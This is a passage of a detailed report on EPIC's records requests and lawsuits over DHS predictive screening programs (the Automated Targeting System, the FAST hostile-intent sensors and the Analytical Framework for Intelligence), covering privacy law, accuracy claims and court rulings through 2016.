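# EPIC's Investigations of Predictive Screening at the US Department of Homeland Security

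## EPIC, its legal tools and the first dispute over traveler risk scores, 2006–2012

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), founded in 1994, is a nonprofit organization in Washington, D.C., that litigates and campaigns on privacy and open government. It comments on proposed federal rules, requests government records and sues agencies that withhold them. Since 2006, EPIC has used all three methods to find out how the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) predicts who is dangerous.

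Predictive screening, as DHS has used or planned it, picks out people whom no officer yet suspects of anything. EPIC has investigated four such programs. The Automated Targeting System (ATS), the subject of the first dispute, flags risk by comparing travelers and cargo with rules and other records. Future Attribute Screening Technology was a research program to infer hostile intent from bodily and behavioral signals. The Analytical Framework for Intelligence (AFI) is a search and analysis platform that draws on ATS. The Extreme Vetting Initiative was a 2017 proposal to automate the vetting of visa applicants.

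### The legal tools

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records without giving a reason. The agency normally has 20 working days to decide whether to comply. If it refuses or does not respond, the requester can sue in federal district court, where the agency must justify whatever it withholds.

An agency can withhold a record only under one of FOIA's nine exemptions. Exemption 7(E), the most relevant here, covers law enforcement records that would reveal techniques, procedures or guidelines. Its scope became the central question in EPIC's later suit over AFI. Even where an exemption applies, the agency must release any part of the record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt text, which is why FOIA releases often have passages blacked out.

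A requester who has never seen a document has difficulty challenging the decision to withhold it, so courts require the agency to produce a Vaughn index, named after *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a 1973 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington. In the index, the agency lists each record or passage it has withheld, names the exemption and explains why it applies. The requester can then challenge those explanations.

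The Privacy Act of 1974 is narrower. It applies to a "system of records", a group of records from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name or other identifier, and it protects only US citizens and lawful permanent residents. EPIC's *Customs and Border Protection’s Automated System Targets U.S. Citizens* (2006) lists people's rights under the Act to ask to see their records, request corrections, and go to court if the agency refuses access. The agency may keep only information that is relevant and necessary to its purpose.

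Agencies can exempt themselves from many of these duties by issuing a rule, and two of the provisions that allow this matter for ATS. Subsection (j)(2) is open to agencies that enforce the criminal law. Subsection (k)(2) covers other investigatory material for law enforcement, but someone who loses a right, privilege or benefit because of the file can generally see it.

Agencies publish two kinds of document under this body of law. A system of records notice describes a database, the people in it and its "routine uses", which are disclosures outside the agency that don't require the consent of the person concerned. A privacy impact assessment, based on later statutes, analyzes a system's privacy risks. Agencies write both documents about their own systems, and in 2006 the public had little other information.

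### How ATS assesses a traveler

ATS belongs to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the DHS agency that inspects people and goods at the border. It began as a tool for choosing which cargo to inspect. According to DHS's *Discussion of Public Comments Received on the Automated Targeting System*, the cargo components have run since about 1997 and the passenger component, ATS-P, since 1999 or 2000 (the document includes both dates). Until 2006, the only system of records notice that covered any part of ATS was the one for an older law enforcement database, the Treasury Enforcement Communications System (TECS).

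The Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2006), published on November 2, gave ATS its own notice and listed the data the system takes in. Airlines supply the passenger name record, the file that a carrier or travel agent creates when someone books a trip. It can include the traveler's address, phone number, email, payment details, seat number, number of bags and history of missed flights, as well as whether the ticket is one-way and any free-text remarks. Carriers also send passenger manifest data through a separate system. TECS supplies law enforcement files, and CBP adds records of people who cross the land border by car or on foot.

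ATS searches these records with what DHS in 2006 called a "rule based query", which associates each person with a level of risk. CBP writes the rules and keeps them secret, but one example became public when CBS News' *Outrage Brews Over Traveler Terror Scores* quoted a DHS document on data mining. Under that rule, a person who sponsors more than one fiancée for immigration at the same time counts as a likely case of fraud. ATS stores each assessment with a record of the rules that produced it and, for most data, a pointer to the underlying files.

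Bennie Thompson, the Mississippi Democrat about to take over the House Homeland Security Committee, gave the fullest public description of the next step. CBP had briefed his staff on December 11, 2006. In *Comments of Rep. Bennie G. Thompson* (2006), he explained that ATS checks each passenger against watch lists and separately performs a risk assessment. If either finds something, the record goes to a CBP officer at the National Targeting Center, who decides whether the passenger needs more scrutiny before boarding or on arrival. That scrutiny can include closer questioning, a search or a second look at travel documents. The passenger can then be denied boarding, arrested or, if a foreigner, refused entry.

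The design had changed little by January 2017. In the Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Automated Targeting System* (2017), CBP divided the work into three functions: comparison with law enforcement and intelligence databases, rules that match travelers against suspicious patterns, and a "federated query" that lets an officer search many databases at once for everything about one person. When a traveler's data match a rule, CBP officers review the match to confirm that they are still interested in that person. CBP also stated that a rule may point to someone with no previous connection to any law enforcement action. Most of the dispute over ATS stems from this ability to flag people whom no official has put on a watch list.

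### The objections of 2006

EPIC's first complaint was that a system for screening cargo had become one for screening people without anyone announcing it. EPIC noted that as late as March 2006, a witness from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditing arm of Congress, had described ATS as a computer model for choosing which oceangoing containers to inspect. EPIC's article wrongly described the November notice as a proposal to start profiling travelers. CBP had already been assessing passengers for about seven years, which strengthens the complaint about secrecy. A DHS spokesman disputed the secrecy, telling the Los Angeles Times for *Data mining won’t catch terrorists* that the department had informed Congress many times since 2003. Still, CBS News found that even some law enforcement officers had thought ATS screened only cargo.

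EPIC also cited GAO testimony about cargo screening as evidence that the system did not work. Richard Stana of the GAO had told a Senate hearing in March that CBP lacked reasonable assurance that ATS was effective. The concern was that inspectors would overlook dangerous containers. The testimony is a fair reason to ask how well the passenger rules perform, but it is poor evidence that they perform badly.

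DHS offered little evidence that ATS worked. Officials could not tell CBS News whether it had caught any terrorists. A CBP spokesman said that federal agents turned back about 45 foreign criminals a day at the border, but could not say how many of them ATS had identified. When commenters demanded that DHS show the system works, the department replied that ATS was not in its infancy and gave the dates when its parts went into service. Elsewhere in the reply, it said airline data had helped officers intercept hundreds of terrorist suspects and criminal violators. In response to a comment about false positives, it gave no error rate but said that advance data lets officers clear up mistakes before a traveler lands.

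Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, made a statistical objection in the Los Angeles Times. Harper and Jeff Jonas, a scientist at IBM, had compared the hunt for terrorists to direct marketing, where only a small percentage of the people a company targets buy anything. That error rate is tolerable in marketing, but not for a border agency that attaches suspicion to people. Harper added that too little is known about what terrorists look like in the data to compare millions of travelers against them. DHS countered that ATS-P was not data mining under Congress's definition, which covers searches for a predictive pattern that do not start from a specific person's identifiers. It argued that CBP's assessments rest on actual cases and intelligence. This explains where the rules come from but not how often they pick out the wrong person, and Harper's objection applies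 to rules written by analysts as much as to those found by computers.

DHS proposed to keep assessments for up to 40 years, reasoning that a terrorist or other criminal might remain active that long. It planned to keep low-risk assessments too, in case a traveler's profile changed. Thompson, who strongly supported passenger screening in general, called this "patently excessive" for citizens who had entered and left the country lawfully without ever being flagged.

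The Department of Homeland Security exempted the Automated Targeting System (ATS) from the Privacy Act's access provisions, so travelers could not see their records. The department reasoned that people who could not inspect their records could not contest them either. It also listed 15 routine uses, two of which allowed other agencies, including state and foreign ones, to receive ATS data for decisions on hiring, security clearances, licenses and contracts. EPIC called the categories so broad as to be almost meaningless.

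On December 4, 2006, EPIC filed joint comments with 29 other organizations and 16 experts in privacy and technology. Computerwoche's *Privacy groups rip terrorist risk-rating plan* reported that they called ATS a "massive black box" and asked DHS to suspend it. If DHS went ahead anyway, the signatories wanted court-enforceable rights of access and correction, and limits on what data CBP collected and how it used them. DHS extended the comment period to December 29 and received 641 comments, but ATS continued to operate.

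The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, brought the FOIA suit over ATS that December. According to EFF's chronology, DHS gave it documents in batches from May 2007 to July 2009. EPIC did not sue over traveler risk assessments until 2014, in a case about AFI.

### "Scores" and the spending ban

DHS at first accepted the word "score" for its assessments of travelers, then rejected it. At the start of December 2006 Paul Rosenzweig, an acting assistant secretary, told reporters that they could call it scoring and that "it can be reduced to a number." Later that month officials told Thompson's staff that ATS-P did no scoring and produced only a "flag/no flag" result, which depended on links between a traveler's data and known or suspected terrorist activity. By August 2007 DHS's official position was that it scored cargo but not travelers.

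The 2017 assessment distinguishes more clearly between cargo and travelers. For incoming cargo, ATS applies weighted rules and gives each shipment a score, and in some places it automatically holds shipments above a threshold. A traveler either fits a scenario or does not. On whether ATS scores travelers, the published documents therefore favor DHS, though Rosenzweig's remark fits them poorly. Most of EPIC's case survives this correction, because DHS had itself written in November 2006 that ATS associates each person with a level of risk, and a secret flag is as hard to contest as a secret number. Still, EPIC was slow to change its wording. In April 2012 its running news page, EPIC's *Automated Targeting System*, still described a program that assigns travelers "a risk assessment number".

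The other argument was based on Section 514 of the department's appropriations act for 2007, which restricted spending on Secure Flight, a program to screen domestic airline passengers, and on any "follow-on or successor passenger prescreening program". Barry Steinhardt of the American Civil Liberties Union read this as a ban on rating innocent travelers who were not on a watch list. So did the Identity Project, a group that defends the freedom to travel. Its website, Papers, Please! (2006), reported that the representative who drafted the law had said that what DHS was doing "clearly goes contrary to what we have in law".

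Michael Chertoff, the secretary of homeland security, disagreed. He told the Associated Press that the statute did not bar the department from spending money to analyze the risks of people entering the country. DHS later replied in writing that Secure Flight concerned domestic passengers boarding airplanes, while ATS-P dealt with people arriving at the border. It added that Congress had funded ATS since the late 1990s and had given its passenger program $37 million for 2005 and $28 million for 2006. DHS also argued that ATS could not be a successor to Secure Flight because it came first.

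That last point is a strong argument from the statute's wording. It is a weaker response to the drafter's account of what Congress was trying to stop, although courts give little weight to what a legislator says about a statute after it has passed. The department kept using ATS, so its reading prevailed in practice.

### What DHS changed in August 2007

On August 6, 2007, DHS replaced its notice with *Privacy Act of 1974; U.S. Customs and Border Protection, Automated Targeting System* (2007), which cut the general retention period from 40 years to 15. Officers would have ordinary access to airline records for seven years. For the next eight, they would need a senior official's approval and an identifiable case, threat or risk. Data linked to an active law enforcement matter could stay available until the matter ended.

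People of any nationality could now ask to see their own airline booking data and have errors corrected, which DHS described as a clarification of existing policy. DHS also deleted the two routine uses that had allowed ATS to be used for background checks. EPIC welcomed the change but counted only one deleted use.

Travelers still could not see the assessments or the rules, and the list of Privacy Act provisions from which DHS claimed exemption grew. The November 2006 list had covered access, correction and the "relevant and necessary" requirement. The new list added provisions including the duty to keep records accurate and complete enough to treat people fairly, and the section that lets people sue. A separate DHS proposal, *Privacy Act of 1974* (2007), would put the exemptions into the department's regulations. The coalition had asked for rights that a court would enforce, but travelers'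 formal rights were now weaker than before for everything except the booking data.

Some of the department's written answers on these exemptions are weak. Commenters objected that subsection (j)(2) is for criminal files, whereas most people in ATS are law-abiding. DHS replied that CBP must screen everyone to find the offenders, which is true but would justify exempting a file on any population. Others cited the proviso in (k)(2) for people who lose a right or benefit. DHS answered that travelers could see their airline data, but did not say whether someone whom officers turned away could see the assessment behind that decision. For redress, it pointed to a new complaints program for travelers, which could correct airline data and records in other DHS databases.

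EPIC filed again on September 5, 2007. It acknowledged some improvements, called the assessments secret and unreviewable, and urged DHS either to suspend ATS or to apply the Privacy Act to it in full. EFF (2007) told DHS that neither EFF nor the public had enough information to comment fully, because DHS had not yet handed over material that might answer EFF's FOIA request.

### The 2012 expansion and the question of race

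In May 2012 DHS published a notice expanding ATS in the Federal Register (2012). ATS would now hold copies of key parts of many other government databases, partly to speed up searches, and could consult commercial data brokers without copying their files. The system would also cover anyone whom an officer's report named as an associate of a suspect. DHS kept the 15-year limit but added a requirement to mask identities in airline data after six months. In a companion document, *Privacy Act of 1974* (2012), DHS proposed extending the exemptions to the enlarged system.

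EPIC again called for the program's suspension that June. *Privacy Group Asks DHS To Halt Automated Targeting System* (Grande, 2012) reported EPIC's objections that the program skirted the Privacy Act and lacked adequate data security. In its own announcement, EPIC also wrote that CBP makes determinations about individuals based on factors such as race, ethnicity and gender, and collects information on political opinions and religious beliefs. In a later summary of its position, EPIC said that profiling people by race or nationality is unconstitutional.

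The 2012 notice supports part of EPIC's claim. DHS listed race among the physical characteristics that ATS may hold, along with height and eye color, and it also listed nationality and gender. But the notice does not show that any rule used race. EPIC overstated its case on politics and religion. DHS wrote that airline records do not routinely include such information directly. When they do, such as in a request for a religious meal, an automated filter screens out certain terms, and DHS would use those terms only in exceptional circumstances, when someone's life was at risk.

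The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had already given two slightly different answers to the charge of discrimination in its 2007 reply to comments. In one passage it stated without qualification that ATS-P does not select travelers for any "political, religious, racial, or ethnic affiliation", but it did not mention nationality. In another it said the system "does not unconstitutionally discriminate" by religion, nationality, ethnicity, race or gender. The word "unconstitutionally" would allow for rules that use nationality in ways the department considers lawful. Settling the question required access to the rules, but under the 2012 notice travelers could see neither the targeting rules nor the results those rules had produced about them.

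## The FAST program to detect hostile intent, 2008–2015

With Future Attribute Screening Technology (FAST), DHS hoped to assess people from sensor readings of their bodies, rather than from records about them, as ATS does with travelers. The department's research branch, the Science and Technology Directorate, started the program in 2007 on the theory that people who intend to do harm show it in small physical changes that sensors can detect. The program called this intention "mal-intent". EPIC requested records about FAST three times between 2011 and 2014, and sued over the third request.

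### The design

Jennifer Martin, a consultant who helped develop the theory of mal-intent, told Defense Daily in 2008 that it is based on several kinds of cue, including changes in heart rate, breathing, body heat and movement. FAST would combine these cues into one judgment.

In the version DHS demonstrated that year, a person entered a trailer and stood still while a guard asked specific questions. A thermal camera recorded changes in body heat. A laser measured slight movements on the surface of the face or neck, which reveal heartbeat and breathing. Algorithms then analyzed the readings, which took about a minute and still required a human operator. Anyone who seemed suspicious would go on to secondary screening, where an officer might ask more questions and use more sensors before deciding whether the person posed a threat.

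Defense Daily later reported that by late 2010 DHS was also using an eye tracker, a millimeter wave imager and a floor pad that registered body movement. EPIC's page on the case also lists audio recordings, the electrical activity of the skin, and pheromones, which it attributes to the 2008 privacy impact assessment. DHS had given a small contract to researchers at the University of Pennsylvania for a sensor to detect body odors that change with emotion. By 2011 FAST no longer depended on a guard's questions, and its sensors could take readings as someone walked down a corridor.

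A 2010 fact sheet that the Department of Homeland Security (2011) released to EPIC described the algorithm's output as an "objective recommendation for secondary screening". The guard would still make the decision. DHS hoped that FAST would speed up checkpoints and reduce pat-downs and random checks.

Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor, put the trailer together under a one-year, $1.7 million contract. Draper Laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, worked on the algorithms under a $2.6 million contract. FAST was a research program, but DHS had practical use in mind early on. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Draper Labs awarded $2.6 million contract by DHS*, Battelle's trailer was meant for demonstrations and as a potential screening facility for real operations.

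### Tests on volunteers

Researchers had no real attackers to test, so they simulated hostile intent. In 2008 they sent 140 paid volunteers, one at a time, through the trailer at an equestrian center in Maryland. Solomon's *Uncle Sam's 'Mal-intent'* described three groups: volunteers with no mal-intent, volunteers with mal-intent but no device, and volunteers who had to smuggle a "disruptive device" past the sensors. The volunteers knew only that they were taking part in a security screening demonstration. By 2010, according to the fact sheet, more than 800 people had taken part in two demonstrations and four studies.

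DHS gave several accuracy figures, which do not form a clear trend. John Verrico, a spokesman, said the 2008 test had detected mal-intent with 78% accuracy and deception with 80%. Defense Daily reported in late 2010 that a year earlier DHS had said only that the system did better than 50-50. The fact sheet claimed accuracy of up to 81%, but with sensors that touched the body, which the finished system would not use. Bob Middleton, the program manager, put accuracy at about 80% in late 2010 and called it "probably not good enough to use in an operational environment". In May 2011 the journal Nature reported accuracy of around 70%.

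None of these figures separated the types of error, so they do not show how often FAST flagged an innocent volunteer or missed a guilty one. EPIC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief*, filed in 2015, stated that DHS had admitted that FAST wrongly identifies a person as deceptive or hostile one time in five. This statement treats every error as a false alarm. EPIC's source for the admission was a news article.

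### The field test of early 2011

Weinberger's *Terrorist 'Pre-crime' Detector Field Tested in U.S.*, published in Nature on May 27, 2011, reported that DHS had finished a first round of field tests of FAST at the end of March. Verrico would not name the site, saying that publicity could affect later tests. It was in the Northeast and was not an airport, but he called it "a large venue that is a suitable substitute for an operational setting". He had no results to report because DHS was still analyzing them.

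The papers that DHS released to EPIC almost certainly describe the same test, under the name Study 205. An October 2010 presentation set out a plan to collect data at a working site in February and March 2011. The researchers wanted to recruit 100 to 200 people with experience in food service, or possibly security, by offering them pay to work at a one-day "VIP event", for six hours in total. On the first day, recruits would review a consent form and the purpose of the study and answer questionnaires. They would return on another day for a briefing that depended on whether the researchers had assigned them mal-intent, and would be debriefed afterward.

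Emails show that the plan went ahead. By January 25 the organizers had received more than 285 calls and scheduled over 110 people for the first session and 50 for the second. One organizer wrote that most recruits assumed they would be working at the venue when they returned, "although it is not stated to them". The researchers wanted recruits to believe the event was real because people who knew they were in an experiment might not react as they would at a real checkpoint.

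These papers describe paid recruits who went through a consent procedure, and they show no sign that DHS scanned passers-by. It is less clear how much the recruits knew, because DHS blacked out the briefings and the debriefing, citing FOIA's exemption for internal deliberations. EPIC, however, described FAST as covert surveillance and claimed that DHS was collecting information on members of the public who had probably not consented. John Verdi, who directed EPIC's open government work, told Solomon that the program carried great privacy risks.

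Engadget's *US Department of Homeland Security developing system to predict criminal intent*, relaying a report by the technology site CNET, described a trial on DHS employees. This description does not match the plan for Study 205 and may refer to a different test.

### The scientific objections

FAST relied on a long chain of inference. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Behavioral Science and Security* (2011) described a similar chain for SPOT, a Transportation Security Administration (TSA) program in which human observers looked for suspicious behavior at airports: someone who plans harm must conceal it, concealment causes stress, and stress shows as emotion. The committee's staff found a scientific basis for detecting emotion, a weaker one for detecting deceit, and little or no evidence for detecting intent.

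They also quoted a 2008 report by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. The council found that the evidence linking bodily signals to mental states was strongest for simple states such as arousal, weak for deception and "nonexistent" for terrorist intent. But the council supported more laboratory research, which is a fair defense of FAST as an experiment. In November 2013, according to a lawsuit by the ACLU, the Government Accountability Office again found that the available evidence did not support using behavioral indicators to identify threats to aviation. That finding concerned SPOT, but FAST depended on some of the same assumptions.

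Daniel Martin, FAST's research director, and two colleagues published a 2010 study of 40 native Arabic-speaking men that linked an intent to deceive with a variation in heart rate. This small study of deception could not show that the same signal would stand out among tired and nervous travelers.

Tom Ormerod, a psychologist at Lancaster University, told Weinberger that even a fingerprint scan at immigration raises most legitimate travelers' heart rates. He questioned whether people playing terrorists react as real ones would, and expected both passengers and screeners to behave differently once they knew about the machines. Still, he was encouraged that DHS was gathering data before committing to a policy. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists doubted that mal-intent has a bodily signature at all, and predicted that FAST would produce too many false alarms to work in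 a busy airport.

Aftergood's prediction does not depend on FAST being useless. Terrorists are so rare that even a fairly accurate detector would mostly flag innocent people. Here is an illustrative calculation, with invented numbers for the crowd. Suppose that 1,000,000 people pass through FAST, that 10 of them have hostile intent, and that the system is right 80% of the time about both groups:

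| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hostile intent | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| No hostile intent | 199,998 | 799,992 | 999,990 |

Only about one flag in 25,000 is correct, even though a flagged person is four times as likely to be hostile as the average person screened. Cutting the share of innocent people flagged to 1% would still leave about 10,000 false flags.

Laboratory tests don't reveal this problem because the researchers choose how many volunteers have mal-intent. If 70 of 140 volunteers had it, the same detector would correctly flag 56 of them and wrongly flag 14 of the others, and a guard could reasonably take each flag seriously.

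DHS answered that a flag only leads to secondary screening by authorized personnel. A few minutes of questioning does much less harm than an arrest, but at this error rate guards would have to question a fifth of the crowd, which is hard to reconcile with faster checkpoints. They would also need some way to recognize the eight hostile people. A search can find a weapon, but it would find nothing on someone like the volunteers who had mal-intent and no device. The National Research Council also objected that people singled out in this way must explain and justify their mental and emotional states.

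### What EPIC's first two requests produced

EPIC filed its first FAST request in June 2011, the month after the Nature report. DHS released the contract and statement of work, technical requirements, a project presentation and the papers on the test site. These documents mentioned a Privacy Threshold Analysis, a short form that DHS uses to decide whether a program needs a full privacy impact assessment. EPIC requested that form in August and received it.

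On October 7, 2011, EPIC announced that it had uncovered a "Minority Report" scanning program, a reference to the 2002 film in which police arrest murderers before they kill. It added that DHS was considering FAST for conventions and sporting events and had already tested it in the field. The records support both statements. The fact sheet lists border crossings and "large public events such as sporting events or conventions" as possible sites for a mobile version. DHS also wrote that the system needed to mature before anyone deployed it.

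The comparison with the film is much looser. FAST looked for an intention that a person already had, and it made a recommendation to a guard. EPIC's complaint said the program aimed to predict whether someone "might commit a future criminal act", but cited a CBS News article for this rather than a DHS record. As in the film, though, the authorities would single people out before they had done anything wrong. The fact sheet also partly supports EPIC's charge of covert collection, because DHS wanted people to move freely "while the system discreetly analyzes" their behavior. The charge therefore fits the system DHS hoped to build more closely than it fits the department's treatment of its volunteers.

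Popular Science (2011) reported that FAST also analyzed ethnicity, gender, age and profession, but DHS's fact sheet described the system as neutral on gender, culture and age. The plan for Study 205 included demographic questions for participants, but that does not show that the algorithm used the answers to detect mal-intent. Researchers would need the same information to check whether FAST worked equally well for different groups.

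### The missing privacy assessment

EPIC's most concrete complaint was that DHS had moved FAST out of the laboratory without a new privacy impact assessment. The 2008 assessment had examined the laboratory tests, and Verdi told Solomon that EPIC believed DHS had broken federal law by not performing another.

EPIC appears to be right about the facts. The update DHS issued is dated December 21, 2011, almost nine months after the first round of field tests ended. Whether DHS broke the law is less clear, and no court decided the question. The E-Government Act of 2002 generally requires an assessment before an agency begins a new electronic collection of identifiable information from the public. DHS maintained in the fact sheet that FAST did not collect such information. That claim is hard to reconcile with sensors that record video, but DHS could also have argued that the 2008 assessment already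 covered similar work on volunteers.

The update's title refers to "Passive Methods for Precision Behavioral Screening". In March 2012, EPIC's *Department of Homeland Security Releases Revised Privacy Impact Assessments* mentioned EPIC's FAST requests alongside news that DHS had revised several assessments. The timing is consistent with EPIC having prompted the update, but EPIC did not claim this, and DHS may have been documenting a new line of research.

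### The 2015 lawsuit and the end of the program

EPIC noticed new contracting activity around FAST and filed its third request on October 20, 2014. It asked for contracts and other documents on field testing, technical specifications for storing sensor data, recordings of tests, and plans for future field tests. It later limited the request to documents created after December 13, 2011.

DHS missed FOIA's deadline for a decision, and on February 26, 2015, after 86 business days without one, EPIC sued in federal court in Washington. In announcing the suit, EPIC (2015) again invoked "Minority Report" and accused DHS of using secret algorithms to find behavioral "abnormalities". The complaint sought the records, a Vaughn index of anything DHS withheld, and EPIC's legal costs. DHS acknowledged the request on March 16, more than two weeks after the suit was filed.

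The court issued a production order on May 7, and DHS sent its final response and documents four days later. The documents included the December 2011 privacy assessment, which EPIC had already cited in its complaint with a link to DHS's website. The two sides kept filing status reports through the summer. On October 14 they told the court that they had resolved the case in principle, according to Law360's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security* (2015). The suit got EPIC a response within three months but did not produce a ruling on what an agency must disclose about a predictive algorithm.

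It is unclear when FAST ended, and there is no sign that DHS ever used it at a working checkpoint. In *FAST System*, Bittle (2019) asked DHS for any FAST records produced between January 2016 and June 2019. DHS closed the request that December and later sent its response in four parts because the file was too large for one email. The program may therefore have kept producing records after EPIC's suit, although this does not show that DHS was still testing anyone.

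## The lawsuit over the Analytical Framework for Intelligence, 2014–2017

EPIC filed its suit over the Analytical Framework for Intelligence (AFI) seven months before the FAST suit. The AFI case lasted three years and produced three rulings.

### What AFI does

CBP put AFI into service in August 2012 so that its analysts could search many databases from one place. According to the Department of Homeland Security's *Analytical Framework for Intelligence (AFI) System of Records* (2012), AFI copies selected data from CBP and other DHS systems, partly through ATS, and builds an index from them. When an analyst enters a search term, the index shows which systems hold a matching record. Analysts can also query State Department and FBI records, commercial databases and the internet.

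AFI gives analysts tools for finding connections that are not obvious. Link analysis draws a network of relationships, and might show that two apparently unconnected travelers gave the same phone number. Another tool examines the timing of events. According to a 2012 DHS report quoted in The Verge's *Documents suggest Palantir could help power Trump's 'extreme vetting' of immigrants* (2016), this kind of analysis "can be used to predict future activities". Courthouse News' *Watchdog Seeks Info on U.S. Border Snoops*, an article on EPIC's complaint, also mentioned anomaly detection, which looks for records that break a usual pattern, and predictive modeling, which uses past data to estimate what is likely to happen. An analyst who finds something can create an alert or write a report for other DHS officers, who can read the report but cannot search the underlying data.

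Some of the leads come from ATS, which applies CBP's rules to travelers' data. AFI's index includes people associated with matches to those rules, so an analyst can start from a traveler ATS has flagged and look into that person's relatives, employment and earlier trips.

DHS's notice does not support EPIC's frequent claim that AFI itself assigns "risk assessments" to travelers. One of AFI's stated purposes is to identify people who may pose a risk, but DHS described analysts doing this through research, and it listed rule matches among the data that AFI takes from other systems. EPIC seems to have confused AFI with ATS. The difference matters for the lawsuit because the rules that flag travelers belong to ATS, which EPIC's request did not mention.

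### Whether AFI covers domestic travelers

In July 2015, EPIC (2015) stated that CBP uses AFI to assess travelers, including US citizens "traveling solely within the United States". That is a much larger group than people who cross the border.

AFI covers US citizens, including some who may never leave the country. Its index can include importers, booking agents, owners of vehicles that cross the border, and anyone whom an officer's report names as an associate of a suspect. The notice describes travelers more narrowly, as people who enter, leave or cross the United States, or who pass through other places where CBP has "an enforcement or operational presence". That phrase is broad enough to include some domestic trips, such as a drive through one of CBP's inland checkpoints.

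Passengers on domestic flights normally go through a different system. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Risk-Based Approaches to Airline Passenger Screening*, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses Secure Flight to check every passenger against watch lists, while CBP uses ATS to assess international passengers. The Identity Project, a frequent critic of both agencies, makes the same distinction on its website, Papers, Please!

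EPIC may have been thinking of plans to connect the two systems. EPIC's *Department of Homeland Security Expands Use of Watch Lists* (2012) reported that DHS intended to incorporate ATS into Secure Flight, and an ATS privacy assessment by the Department of Homeland Security mentions new information sharing between TSA and CBP. A weaker hint is that U.S. Customs and Border Protection (2015), in its reply to EPIC's records request, invoked one exemption on TSA's behalf to protect screening procedures. But when CBP explained the same exemption to the court that May, it cited taxpayer identification numbers in contracts, so the mention of TSA in the reply may simply have been standard text.

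None of this shows CBP using AFI to assess people because they took a domestic flight. EPIC's statement is true of some citizens who appear in AFI for other reasons, but the public record does not support it for domestic travelers in general.

### The request and CBP's response

EPIC sent its request on April 8, 2014. CBP had not responded when EPIC sued on July 18, well past FOIA's deadline. The agency later described its searches to the court in U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2015):

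| What EPIC requested | What CBP found |
|---|---|
| AFI training modules, request forms and final guidance | 51 documents |
| Any documents discussing sources or uses of information not held in DHS databases | 2 documents, without a full search |
| Contracts and communications about AFI with companies that compile and sell personal data | 9 contract documents |
| A privacy compliance report begun in August 2013 | The report, 34 pages long |

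CBP responded on February 5, 2015. Apart from the privacy report, it had found 358 pages. It released 89 in full and 267 in part, and withheld the other 2, a draft document about maps.

CBP refused to search fully for documents about outside information because it considered the request too broad. The objection had some merit, since EPIC had not limited this part of the request to AFI, and a literal search would have covered every DHS database. CBP instead asked people who knew AFI to look through the program's files, where they found the map document and the minutes of a meeting about what AFI should include. EPIC did not argue in court that the searches were inadequate, and so gave up its broadest question about where AFI's data might come from.

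CBP withheld the privacy report, saying it was still a draft, but DHS had published the final version on its website on December 19, 2014, almost seven weeks before CBP's letter. CBP said it discovered this only while preparing the court papers it filed in May.

The DHS Privacy Office wrote the report after examining AFI from August 2013 to May 2014. According to a summary on the DHS page for the *Privacy Compliance Review for the Analytical Framework for Intelligence*, CBP ran AFI "with sensitivity to privacy and data aggregation risks". But CBP had also added tools that combined more data than the original 2012 privacy assessment had foreseen, and the office made 16 recommendations. Of everything EPIC requested, this report was probably the most useful for judging AFI's effects on privacy. DHS published it, though it is unclear whether EPIC's suit influenced the timing.

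### Palantir and the training papers

U.S. Customs and Border Protection redacted most of the substance of many of the pages it gave EPIC. Its brochure *Analytical Framework for Intelligence* (2015) lists six key features, including "Improved Effectiveness and Efficiency" and "Adherence to All Privacy and Security Policies", but items two to four are blank.

The training papers contained dozens of references to Palantir, a data analysis company that Peter Thiel co-founded. Spencer Woodman reported on the papers in The Verge on December 21, 2016, when Thiel was advising Donald Trump's presidential transition. In a two-and-a-half-day training course, classes labeled "Palantir" took up a full day, more than any other subject. CBP had blacked out the whole of a "Palantir Quick Reference Card". According to one of the few legible passages, AFI users could access both AFI and Palantir data. On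 another page, instructors were asked to remind students not to look up their neighbors, famous people or themselves.

Woodman also searched the government's public contract database and found that CBP had obtained Palantir licenses through three other companies between 2010 and 2013, for nearly $1.5 million in total. Palantir's name was not visible in the contracts CBP had released to EPIC, although the names of two of the three companies were.

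EPIC's *CBP Plans to Exempt Social Media Data from Legal Protections* (2017) later claimed that the lawsuit had uncovered Palantir's role in AFI. The claim is fair, since the training papers came from the suit. CBP had also confirmed part of the connection seven months before Woodman's article, when its *Defendant's Consolidated Reply and Opposition to Plaintiff's Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2016) listed "AFI and Palantir Reference Cards" among the withheld records.

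Palantir's role is less clear. CBP's lawyers referred to a Palantir application within AFI, and the amount of training suggests that analysts used it heavily. John Tran, a lawyer for EPIC, went further and told The Verge that the papers suggested an "active role in management and upkeep of the system". Fortune (2016) reported that Palantir was working with CBP on a system that "tracks citizens and determines whether they are a risk". The papers do not show that Palantir's software made that determination. CBP did not answer Woodman's questions, and Palantir did not respond to a request for comment.

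EPIC learned little from the papers about how CBP calculates risk. Woodman found the records too heavily redacted to give much insight into AFI, and Tran said that EPIC still did not know what factors went into an assessment. This was partly because EPIC had requested training material and contracts but not targeting rules, accuracy tests or error rates. EPIC could reasonably have hoped that the training modules would explain the rules. CBP told the court that releasing them would reveal its "targeting and inspection techniques", which suggests that the modules contained at least some of what EPIC wanted.

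### What EPIC won in February 2016

By the time the case reached Judge Reggie Walton of the federal district court in Washington, the two sides disagreed only about Exemption 7(E), which covers law enforcement techniques. EPIC had accepted CBP's other grounds for withholding material.

Walton ruled on February 17, 2016. According to the Department of Justice's summary, *Elec. Privacy and Info. Ctr. v. CBP* (2016), he found that CBP had described the withheld material only in broad categories, without page references. Its statements that the records concerned the "use", "navigation" and "capabilities" of AFI were "minimally descriptive", and he could not tell from them which techniques the agency wanted to protect.

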